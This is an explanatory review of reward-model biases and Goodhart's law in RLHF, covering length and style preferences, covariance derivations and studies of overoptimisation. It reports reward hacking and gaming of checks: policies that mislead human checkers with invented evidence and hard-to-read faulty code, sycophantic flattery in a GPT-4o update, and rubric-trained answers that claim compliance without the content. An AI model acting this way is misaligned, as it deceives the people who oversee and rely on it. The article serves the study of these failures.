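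Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was long, sometimes scoring a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can create the opposite bias. Alternatively, expanding the solutions may have made them worse. A primary-school problem rarely needs 477 words, and the model that added the words may have introduced confusing or mistaken steps. A reward model could reasonably deduct points for padding, but not so many that a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one.

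The direction of the bias also depends on the material. Fein and colleagues cite one of the Skywork reward models as an example of a model that penalises long maths solutions. On RewardBench 2, which covers a wide range of prompts, the same model's scores rose with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. Part of either correlation may reflect better answers being longer. Still, a developer would reach different conclusions about the Skywork model's length bias by testing it only on maths or only on RewardBench 2.

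Fein and colleagues also tested tone by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When the correct answer had this phrase, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the phrase, although a wrong answer that admits doubt is better for the reader. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found a similar weakness in human raters, who missed more factual errors in assertive answers.

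Reward models also respond to aspects of style that are harder to name or count than bullet points. The scores from all five reward models correlated with how much more typical a text was of a particular language model than of others. These correlations averaged only about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models.

### Contrasting phrases

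Researchers are still finding new features of this kind. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studied antithesis, in which a writer rejects one idea to assert another. Readers often associate phrases such as "not X but Y" with chatbots. The study focuses on "rather than", which was about seven times as frequent in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. "Not X but Y" rose much less, from 0.10 to 0.13 uses per 1,000 words.

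Zamaraeva and colleagues analysed four public datasets to see whether answers with these phrases tend to be preferred. People rated the answers in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 or GPT-4o rated those in UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data. The table gives the odds that an answer with the phrase was preferred, relative to an answer of the same length without it. A value of 1 means no association.

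| Phrase | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 data (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| "not only X but Y" | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| "not X but Y" | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

For two otherwise evenly matched answers, odds of 1.37 correspond to a 58% chance of winning. Answers with "not only X but Y" did well in all four datasets, but the AI judges tended to reject answers with "not X but Y", so the familiar complaint about this phrase can't simply be blamed on the preferences of these two judges. The associations are adjusted only for length, so answers with these phrases may have been better in other ways.

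In a separate test that comes closer to isolating the effect of "rather than", Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences containing the phrase from their collection of papers. They made two further versions of each, one without the "rather than" clause and one that replaced it with a clause of equal length that made no contrast. Four Skywork reward models scored the original higher than the shortened version in 76% to 89% of cases. The replacement clause produced between 54% and 70% of the same gain, so most of the benefit came from having more text. The original still scored higher than the replacement in 67% to 71% of cases. With only one replacement per sentence, this advantage could come from the contrast or from what the original clause said.

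These reward models belong to the same Skywork family as three of the models that Fein and colleagues tested, some of which may penalise long maths solutions. The two findings are compatible because adding a clause to a sentence is very different from expanding a complete solution to almost three times its length. A single figure for "length bias" would hide this difference.

Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that contrasting phrases spread because a preference pair covers only one exchange. A single "rather than" can make an answer look careful, and votes on single exchanges don't capture how tiresome the phrase becomes with repetition. Two of the researchers labelled uses in papers without knowing their source. Each found roughly one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying. A typical paper had several uses, so they estimate that about half of the papers contain at least one that would annoy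 a given reader.

The evidence that preference training caused the increase is weak. Tülu 3 is an open model with published versions from each stage of training, and Zamaraeva and colleagues had three of these versions write papers. "Rather than" was no more frequent after preference training and reinforcement learning than before them. The papers were short and contained few uses, so the comparison could have missed a small effect. The phrase may also have other causes. In UltraFeedback, the models that wrote the answers received randomly chosen instructions. An instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, compared with an instruction to be helpful.

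## Why a correlate stops tracking quality under optimisation

A reward model that gives extra points for length can still rank existing answers fairly well, because longer answers are often better. Its scores become a worse guide to quality when a developer uses them to select new answers or train a model to produce them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which was originally about British monetary policy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something.

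Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as one where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. When the relationship weakens, quality may rise more slowly as the proxy rises, stay level, or fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a rising proxy with falling quality as its signal of overoptimisation, and warns against relying on the gap between the two because it changes with the proxy's units.

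### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, which often occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals quality plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus for bold text, and good and bad answers are equally likely to contain it. The highest-scoring of 64 answers will probably be better than average and have more bold text, so its score overstates its quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this variant seems the easiest to deal with, since anyone who knows how noisy the score is can use Bayes' theorem to discount the score.

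In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to answers unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the correlate and quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses length as its example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, even when extra words no longer help. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons for this kind of failure. A simple rule may fit the observed range but go wrong beyond it, like a straight line fitted to part of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change at some boundary, for instance when an answer is so long that the chat application cuts off its conclusion.

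Padding an answer is a case of causal Goodhart. Longer answers normally contain more information because it takes words to convey information. Padding adds words without information, so length becomes a less reliable sign of how informative an answer is. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades, which teaches the students nothing. Choosing the longer of two ordinary drafts is less risky because the longer one probably contains more information. Training can make a policy more informative or just wordier, and a length bonus rewards both.

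Length and quality can also be correlated because they share a cause, such as the difficulty of the prompt. Difficulty is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the correlation it produces disappears among those answers. A policy chooses among answers to one prompt at a time, so it can't use this correlation to improve them.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal exploits the proxy. The operators of a leaderboard want to measure quality, but a developer may mainly want a high rank. If the developer knows that voters like long answers with headings, it can train a model to write them, whether or not they help the reader. In principle, the policy could also manipulate the reward model. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its models as too weak to do this but said that later ones might be able to.

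### How optimisation changes expected quality

These variants describe why a proxy fails but not when. For training with a KL penalty, a short calculation gives the exact condition. Let R be the reward and let λ be 1/β, the inverse of the penalty's weight, so that a larger λ means more optimisation pressure. The optimal policy is then

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(λR(y)) / Z(λ)

Z(λ) is the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(λR(y)) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The derivative of log Z(λ) is E_λ[R], the average reward under the current policy. A small increase in λ therefore changes the probability of each answer at the rate

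dπ_λ(y)/dλ = π_λ(y) · (R(y) − E_λ[R])

Answers with above-average reward become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Multiplying both sides by the quality V(y) of each answer and adding up over all answers gives

dE_λ[V]/dλ = E_λ[ V · (R − E_λ[R]) ] = Cov_λ(V, R)

Expected quality thus changes at a rate equal to the covariance of quality and reward under the current policy. More pressure raises expected quality only while higher-scoring answers still tend to be better among those the policy now produces. The same calculation with R in place of V gives the variance of R, which can't be negative, so the average score never falls as pressure increases, even if quality does.

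Testing a reward model on a fixed set of audit answers measures the covariance between reward and quality in those answers. If they came from the reference policy, the test shows whether the first small step of optimisation will improve quality, but the covariance can change as the policy moves.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, proposes monitoring this during training by tracking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a window of recent answers. It treats a drift to zero or below as an indication of Goodhart's law. The covariance formula supports checking the sign of the correlation, but the study also describes a healthy correlation as close to 1, which is stricter than necessary because optimisation improves quality whenever the covariance is positive. The method also requires a measure of true quality for new answers, and developers use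 a proxy largely because such a measure is expensive or unavailable.

### A worked example with length

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let L be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and let its quality be

V = 6L − L² + skill

where skill is unrelated to length and has mean 0 and variance 4. Extra words help up to 300 words and do harm after that. Lengths under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25, so a typical answer has between 100 and 200 words.

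In a straight-line fit to these reference answers, quality rises by 3 points for every 100 words. If the reward model learns exactly this relationship, then R = 3L, and the optimal policy has a mean length of 1.5 + 0.75λ with the same spread of lengths as before.

| λ = 1/β | Mean length in words | Quality predicted by the straight line | Actual expected quality | Correlation of length with quality |
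|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 300 | 11.0 | 8.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 450 | 15.5 | 6.5 | −0.59 |
| 6.67 | 650 | 21.5 | −3.5 | −0.86 |

Quality improves at first, and the correlation reaches zero exactly where expected quality peaks. At λ = 4 the answers are three times as long as the originals and no better. Only the distribution of answers changes from row to row, while the reward model, the value of length and the value of skill stay the same.

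A larger test set would do little to reveal the problem, because only about one reference answer in 740 is longer than 300 words, the range where extra length does harm. The example is also fairly optimistic, because it assumes that the words the policy adds are as useful as those in naturally longer answers. If the policy padded its answers from the start, quality might not rise at all.

The type of optimisation also matters. Best-of-n can select only from answers that the reference policy already writes. In this example, the best of 250 answers would average about 290 words, and reaching an average of 450 would take hundreds of millions of samples. Reinforcement learning can reach that average more easily because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* makes the same contrast and describes best-of-n as a search close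 to the initial policy.

Best-of-n is not always safe. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers and a reward that weights acceptability at 60% and a spurious score at 40%. One of the three, answer C, could be full of headings and say little.

| Answer | Share under the reference policy | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
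|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the reference policy, reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88, which would look excellent in an audit. A single draw has an average acceptability of 0.74, and taking the best of four raises it to 0.84. But 64 draws have a 73% chance of including answer C, which always wins, so average acceptability drops to 0.54. Answer C leads answer A by only 0.02 points, but that is enough because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

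*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the point at which quality peaks the hacking threshold. It lists four patterns as optimisation pressure increases: quality may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper states a theorem that expected quality has at most one turning point for best-of-n and similar methods, whatever the relationship between score and quality. This is too strong, because expected quality can rise and fall several times if quality does so as the score increases. The conclusion does hold when quality rises and then falls just once as the score increases, as in both of these examples.

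### Which features optimisation amplifies

The covariance formula works for any property of an answer, including whether it contains bold text or flatters the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same reasoning to sycophancy, by which they mean endorsing a user's false belief. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, they show that optimisation changes the share of answers with the feature by

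p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(λ)

Here p is the share of answers with the feature under the reference policy, m₁ is the average of e^(λR) among reference answers with the feature, and m₀ is the same average among those without it. Optimisation amplifies the feature if and only if m₁ is larger than m₀. Under weak pressure, the condition reduces to answers with the feature having a higher average reward than those without it.

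Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high scores can determine whether a feature becomes more common. Suppose all plain answers score 0, while nine in ten answers with bold text score −0.5 and the tenth scores 2. Bold answers score 0.25 points lower on average, so weak optimisation makes bold text rarer. At λ = 1, however, the average of exp(λ × score) is 1.28 for bold answers (m₁) and 1 for plain answers (m₀), so bold text becomes more common. An average score gap measured on existing answers could therefore predict the wrong direction of change.

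Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the votes. If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences, answers with the feature get a higher average reward when their log-odds of beating answers without it are positive on average. Answers with the feature can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose one plain answer is compared with ten formatted ones, nine with a 60% chance of beating it and one with a 1% chance. The formatted answers win 54% of the time, but their average log-odds are slightly negative because the one near-certain loss outweighs the nine mild preferences.

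To test the condition, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As n increased in best-of-n sampling, sycophancy became more common on these prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

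The experiment supports the mechanism for sycophancy. The same mathematics applies to length and formatting, but the experiment doesn't show that they behave the same way in practice, because that depends on how a particular reward model scores them.

### When quality keeps rising

Optimising a flawed proxy does not always make answers worse. If quality V and reward R are jointly normal under the reference policy, optimisation shifts their means but leaves their covariance unchanged. Each unit of λ then adds Cov(V, R) to expected quality and Var(R) to expected reward. As long as the covariance is positive, expected quality keeps rising with λ.

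Gains in quality may be smaller than the score suggests. Suppose the score equals quality plus independent noise, with variances of 4 and 1. Quality then rises by 4 points for every 5 points of score, since the covariance is 4 and the variance of the score is 5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the same ratio for regressional Goodhart. Quality actually fell in the paper's training experiments. The paper concludes that noise of this kind can't explain the fall, and that extremal Goodhart is probably the main cause.

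The gains don't require a normal distribution. If the error is independent of quality, the factor e^(λR) splits into one part for quality and one for error, so the two remain independent under the optimal policy. The covariance of quality and reward then equals the variance of quality, which is positive unless all answers are equally good. In the length example, the reward model's error and quality are not independent because both depend on length.

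A proxy can stop tracking quality under optimisation even if its errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a counterexample in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right about answers with quality above 1 or below −1, but for the middling answers it adds a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality tends to 0 as the required score rises. It actually tends to 1, because the best middling answers need slightly smaller errors to reach that score, but they are still right that quality stops improving however high the score goes.

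Kwa and colleagues' main result concerns heavy-tailed errors, which are more likely to be extreme. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) as x grows, for every positive t. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from that policy close to zero.

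These policies leave nearly all answers alone and make a few extreme ones slightly more likely. Suppose the probability that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average score and increases KL divergence by about 0.15. The policy could instead raise the probability of errors above 1,000,000 to one in 100,000. This also adds at least 10 points but increases KL divergence by only about 0.0003. If the tail were exponential, with a probability of e^(−x) that the error exceeds x, KL divergence would increase by about 10 in both cases.

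When quality itself is light-tailed, its average can't move far while the KL divergence is close to zero, so the policy's answers are on average no better than before even though their score is enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. For a reward model that scores style, the extreme answers might be rare strings of headings or emojis that it has never learned to penalise.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist but acknowledge that training may not find them. A bounded reward would rule them out. Still, the result means that a small KL divergence does not guarantee that a high score reflects better answers.

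Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and chatbot outputs, and used a search algorithm to look for sequences with unusually high rewards. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, although one plot was ambiguous. Producing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They didn't search all possible sequences, and both models are small and dated, so the tails of current reward models remain an open question. Kwa and colleagues suspect that when training against a light-tailed reward model lowers quality, it does so because error and quality are dependent.

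El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the result of optimisation depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the correlation between measure and goal among the highest-scoring cases falls towards zero in the weak form and becomes negative in the strong form.

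### Features that the proxy leaves out

In the length example, the reward model assigns the wrong value to a feature it measures. A proxy can also fail because it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes. People want more of every attribute, but limited resources prevent them all from growing indefinitely. The proxy includes only some of the attributes. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because reducing it any further would have freed resources for an included one.

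This may or may not be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes overall utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold:

- The states that are both possible and at least as good as any given level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do that much damage.

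Diminishing returns help satisfy the compactness condition. For example, the condition holds if the benefit from each further unit of resources put into any attribute shrinks towards zero, the attributes contribute separately to utility and resource use, and increasing an attribute always takes at least some minimum amount of resources.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 0 and the other two at about 7.1, so that utility is 14.1. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises utility until it reaches 20, when all four attributes equal 5. Further optimisation lowers it, back to 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach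 0. If these can't fall below 0, the final state is no worse than the initial one, which is why the theorem needs the condition about how low an attribute can go.

For a chatbot, the limited resource could be the reader's attention. A reward model that scores detail but not the effort of reading would favour answers that take up more and more attention. The theorem applies only to features the proxy leaves out completely, and most reward models give some weight to correctness. It fits better where the votes contain no information about a feature, such as how tiresome a phrase like "rather than" becomes when repeated across exchanges, if people vote on each exchange separately.

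Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the harm. If the optimiser can't change the omitted attributes, a suitable proxy will improve overall utility. People can also regularly update the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time, which works if the optimiser moves slowly between updates and reduces omitted attributes only to gain more of the included ones. But an update that addresses only length may still lead the policy to exploit another feature (reward bias substitution).

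### Saturation

A feature can also stop predicting votes because almost every answer has it. Suppose voters choose an answer with bold text over an otherwise equal plain one 65% of the time. Bold text can affect the result only if one answer has it and the other doesn't. If half of all answers use it, independently of their opponents, 50% of pairs differ in this way. The figure falls to 18% when 90% of answers use bold text and to 2% when 99% do. Bold text then predicts almost nothing about the votes, even though voters still like it just as much.

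Developers still have a reason to keep the feature. If a developer removed bold text from its model's answers, the model would win only 35% of comparisons with otherwise equal competitors. Likewise, if every other model writes 600-word answers, a model that returned to 200 words could lose votes even if the shorter answers served readers better.

The factor p(1 − p) in Shapira and colleagues' formula expresses a similar limit within a single policy. Once nearly all of the policy's answers contain a feature, further optimisation can hardly make the feature more common. Quality does not have to fall in either case. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Scores on one test had predicted scores on another because students differed in those skills, so the correlation weakens as the students become more alike, even if they all do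 better than before.

Dubois and colleagues predict that length will become less predictive of human preferences. This could happen through saturation, as developers copy each other and answers become similar in length, without any change in what voters like. A researcher can check for a change in taste by looking at the pairs in which one answer is still much longer than the other. If voters continue to favour the longer answer in those pairs, their taste hasn't changed. But such pairs become rare with saturation, and the remaining short answers may come from unusual models or be refusals. An experiment that varies length deliberately would give a clearer result.

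## What training against preference signals does to length, style and quality

RLHF often makes a model's answers longer. Before 2023, researchers who noticed this mostly dismissed it as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from the extra length. They took open models with 7 billion parameters that had already been trained on example answers, and trained each one against a reward model using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

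The preference pairs came from three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on StackExchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and its instructions determined which one counted as preferred. For example, the prompt for a rejected answer might ask for an unhelpful response.

Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into length bands 20 tokens wide and calculated how much training raised the average reward within each band. On WebGPT, training raised the average reward by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

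| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain that remains at fixed length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the starting model after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

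The 2% figure is fragile because few WebGPT answers were as short after training as before it, which left few answers of similar length to compare. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, 15.1% of the gain remained when length was held fixed. On Stack, the starting answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy could gain less by lengthening them.

A reward gain that comes from length can still be a gain in quality. The question in one WebGPT prompt was which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. The starting model wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then wrote more than a hundred words about the magnet and the other options.

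### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a score that depends only on an answer's length:

R(y) = 1 − | len(y)/L − 1 |

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the answer has exactly L tokens. L was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. OpenAI models prompted to act as 12 different annotators compared the trained policies' answers with those of the starting model. The policies trained on length alone won about as often as those trained on the learned reward.

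The simulated annotators' preference for long answers does not seem to fully explain these results. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers from the starting model was longer on average than an answer from the length-trained policy, but it won only about half the time. Training on length without a KL penalty also produced longer answers than training with one, but win rates were only 53% and 51% in these two settings. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, so the policy learns to be more descriptive instead. If so, the answers may have improved in quality. The experiment is mainly evidence against the learned reward models, which achieved little that a token count could not.

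These reward models also exaggerated the preference for longer answers in their training data. WebGPT annotators preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and their most confident predictions tended to favor the longer answer, even when it was the wrong choice.

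DPO also lengthened answers in all three settings, so the growth in length didn't depend on PPO. Whether answers grew longer depended on what the preferences rewarded. Short refusals are often harmless, and when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. Optimising those scores did not make answers longer.

Later work limits how far the 2023 percentages apply to current systems. Singhal and colleagues used small models and at most 100,000 preference pairs. The WorldPM models, which learned from far more pairs, came to rely less on length, and some newer reward models even penalise long maths solutions. Reber and colleagues' warning about raw correlations also applies to the 0.72 figure.

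### When a higher reward means worse answers

The experiments by Singhal and colleagues don't show whether human readers would have liked the optimised answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had collected human judgements in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, where they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the models' summaries to those the posters had written, but the models had also learned to write longer summaries, so the researchers checked whether length explained the preference. Adjusting for length lowered it by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time, so length explained only a minority of that model's advantage.

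In a separate experiment, they optimised policies to different degrees against an earlier reward model. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With further optimisation, the reward model predicted continued improvement, but people's preference for the summaries fell. Predicted and actual preference eventually became negatively correlated, which is consistent with the covariance argument.

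Human votes are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced human judgement with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label synthetic preference pairs, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against each proxy. They then scored the results with the gold model. For the experiment, they treated the gold score as true quality, which they could therefore measure at any point.

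They fitted two curves to the gold score, measured relative to the starting policy. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

A larger α means quality improves more for a given amount of optimisation, while a larger β means the gains erode faster. Each method has its own values of α and β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting quality at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative α − β − β log d to zero gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

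With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Quality would not fall back to its starting level until around 200 billion samples, so in practice a developer using best-of-n would miss some of the possible gain long before the answers became worse than the originals.

The fitted coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, and larger proxies allowed higher gold scores. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

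Both studies show that optimising an imperfect proxy can eventually reduce quality, but neither isolates length as the cause. Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length when comparing their final models, but that adjustment doesn't explain why people disliked the overoptimised summaries. Gao and colleagues' design could hide a length problem, because padding counts as an improvement if the gold model rewards it.

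### Approval without correctness

Human voters can also be an imperfect proxy for quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known correct answers, answering questions about long passages and writing programs, and gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check each output. RLHF made the models better at convincing people that their outputs were correct, but not better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for questions and 18.3 for programs.

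The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests a human checker was likely to try. These failures are more serious than padding because they make human checking less reliable. The effect probably depends on the time limit, since a checker with an hour to read the passage would find more of the errors. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from length, confident tone or the content of the arguments.

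OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It released an update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of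 the tests used to decide the release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead.

This is the clearest public case of a tone-related preference signal contributing to a failed release. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so its explanation of the cause is an informed judgement. Flattery is also partly a matter of substance, because a model that validates a bad decision gives worse advice as well as using a warmer tone.

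### Rubrics that reward the presence of content

Many developers now train against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each prompt. An automatic judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Specific criteria should leave less room for general impressions than a single overall score. But *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that policies learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while their answers get worse overall, and that they exploit biases in the judge.

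Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the judge's decisions.

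At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving full credit for a multi-part criterion when the answer covered only some of the parts.

The medical policies were also tested on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with criteria written by doctors. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, but its training reward did not reflect the decline. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, reached 0.316. Responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weaker judge and 2.8 times with the stronger one.

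A better judge can't correct for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or other unwanted content. They suggest this is because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong.

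In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can meet those criteria by adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor. Across checkpoints for the same prompt, longer answers met more of the presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length was unrelated to performance on the criteria about errors and unwanted content.

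The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without it. The panel also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Rating without the rubric | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
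| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The fall in factual correctness is better evidence that a reader would encounter more false claims than that each claim became less reliable. The panel was instructed to count false claims and rate answers on a scale that depended on their number, so a long answer would receive a lower rating than a short one with the same proportion of false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers meeting more presence criteria contained more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20) but did not have a higher error rate (−0.01).

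On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The smaller effects there seem more likely to come from a difference in the questions than from HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding problems. Mahmoud and colleagues link the effects to the rubrics, but the policy never trained on them, and the panel didn't use them for these ratings.

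The evidence that presence criteria caused the growth in length is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run. Retraining with different criterion weights would be a better test. All the ratings came from language models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which monitors training with a similar comparison between a weaker and a stronger judge, warns that its stronger judge is not ground truth either.

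*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a more blatant failure, in which a policy's answers claimed to meet the rubric but lacked the required content. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, keyword matching flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. When the researchers regraded the flagged answers and told the judge to give no credit for such claims alone, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

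That policy had first learned to imitate answers that a teacher model wrote to satisfy the rubric. A second policy began with on-policy distillation, where a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's assessment of them. The keyword search flagged only 1.7% of the second policy's answers, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. Reinforcement learning against a rubric therefore doesn't always produce this behaviour, and a policy's starting behaviour can make a large difference.

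### Generator style in preference pairs

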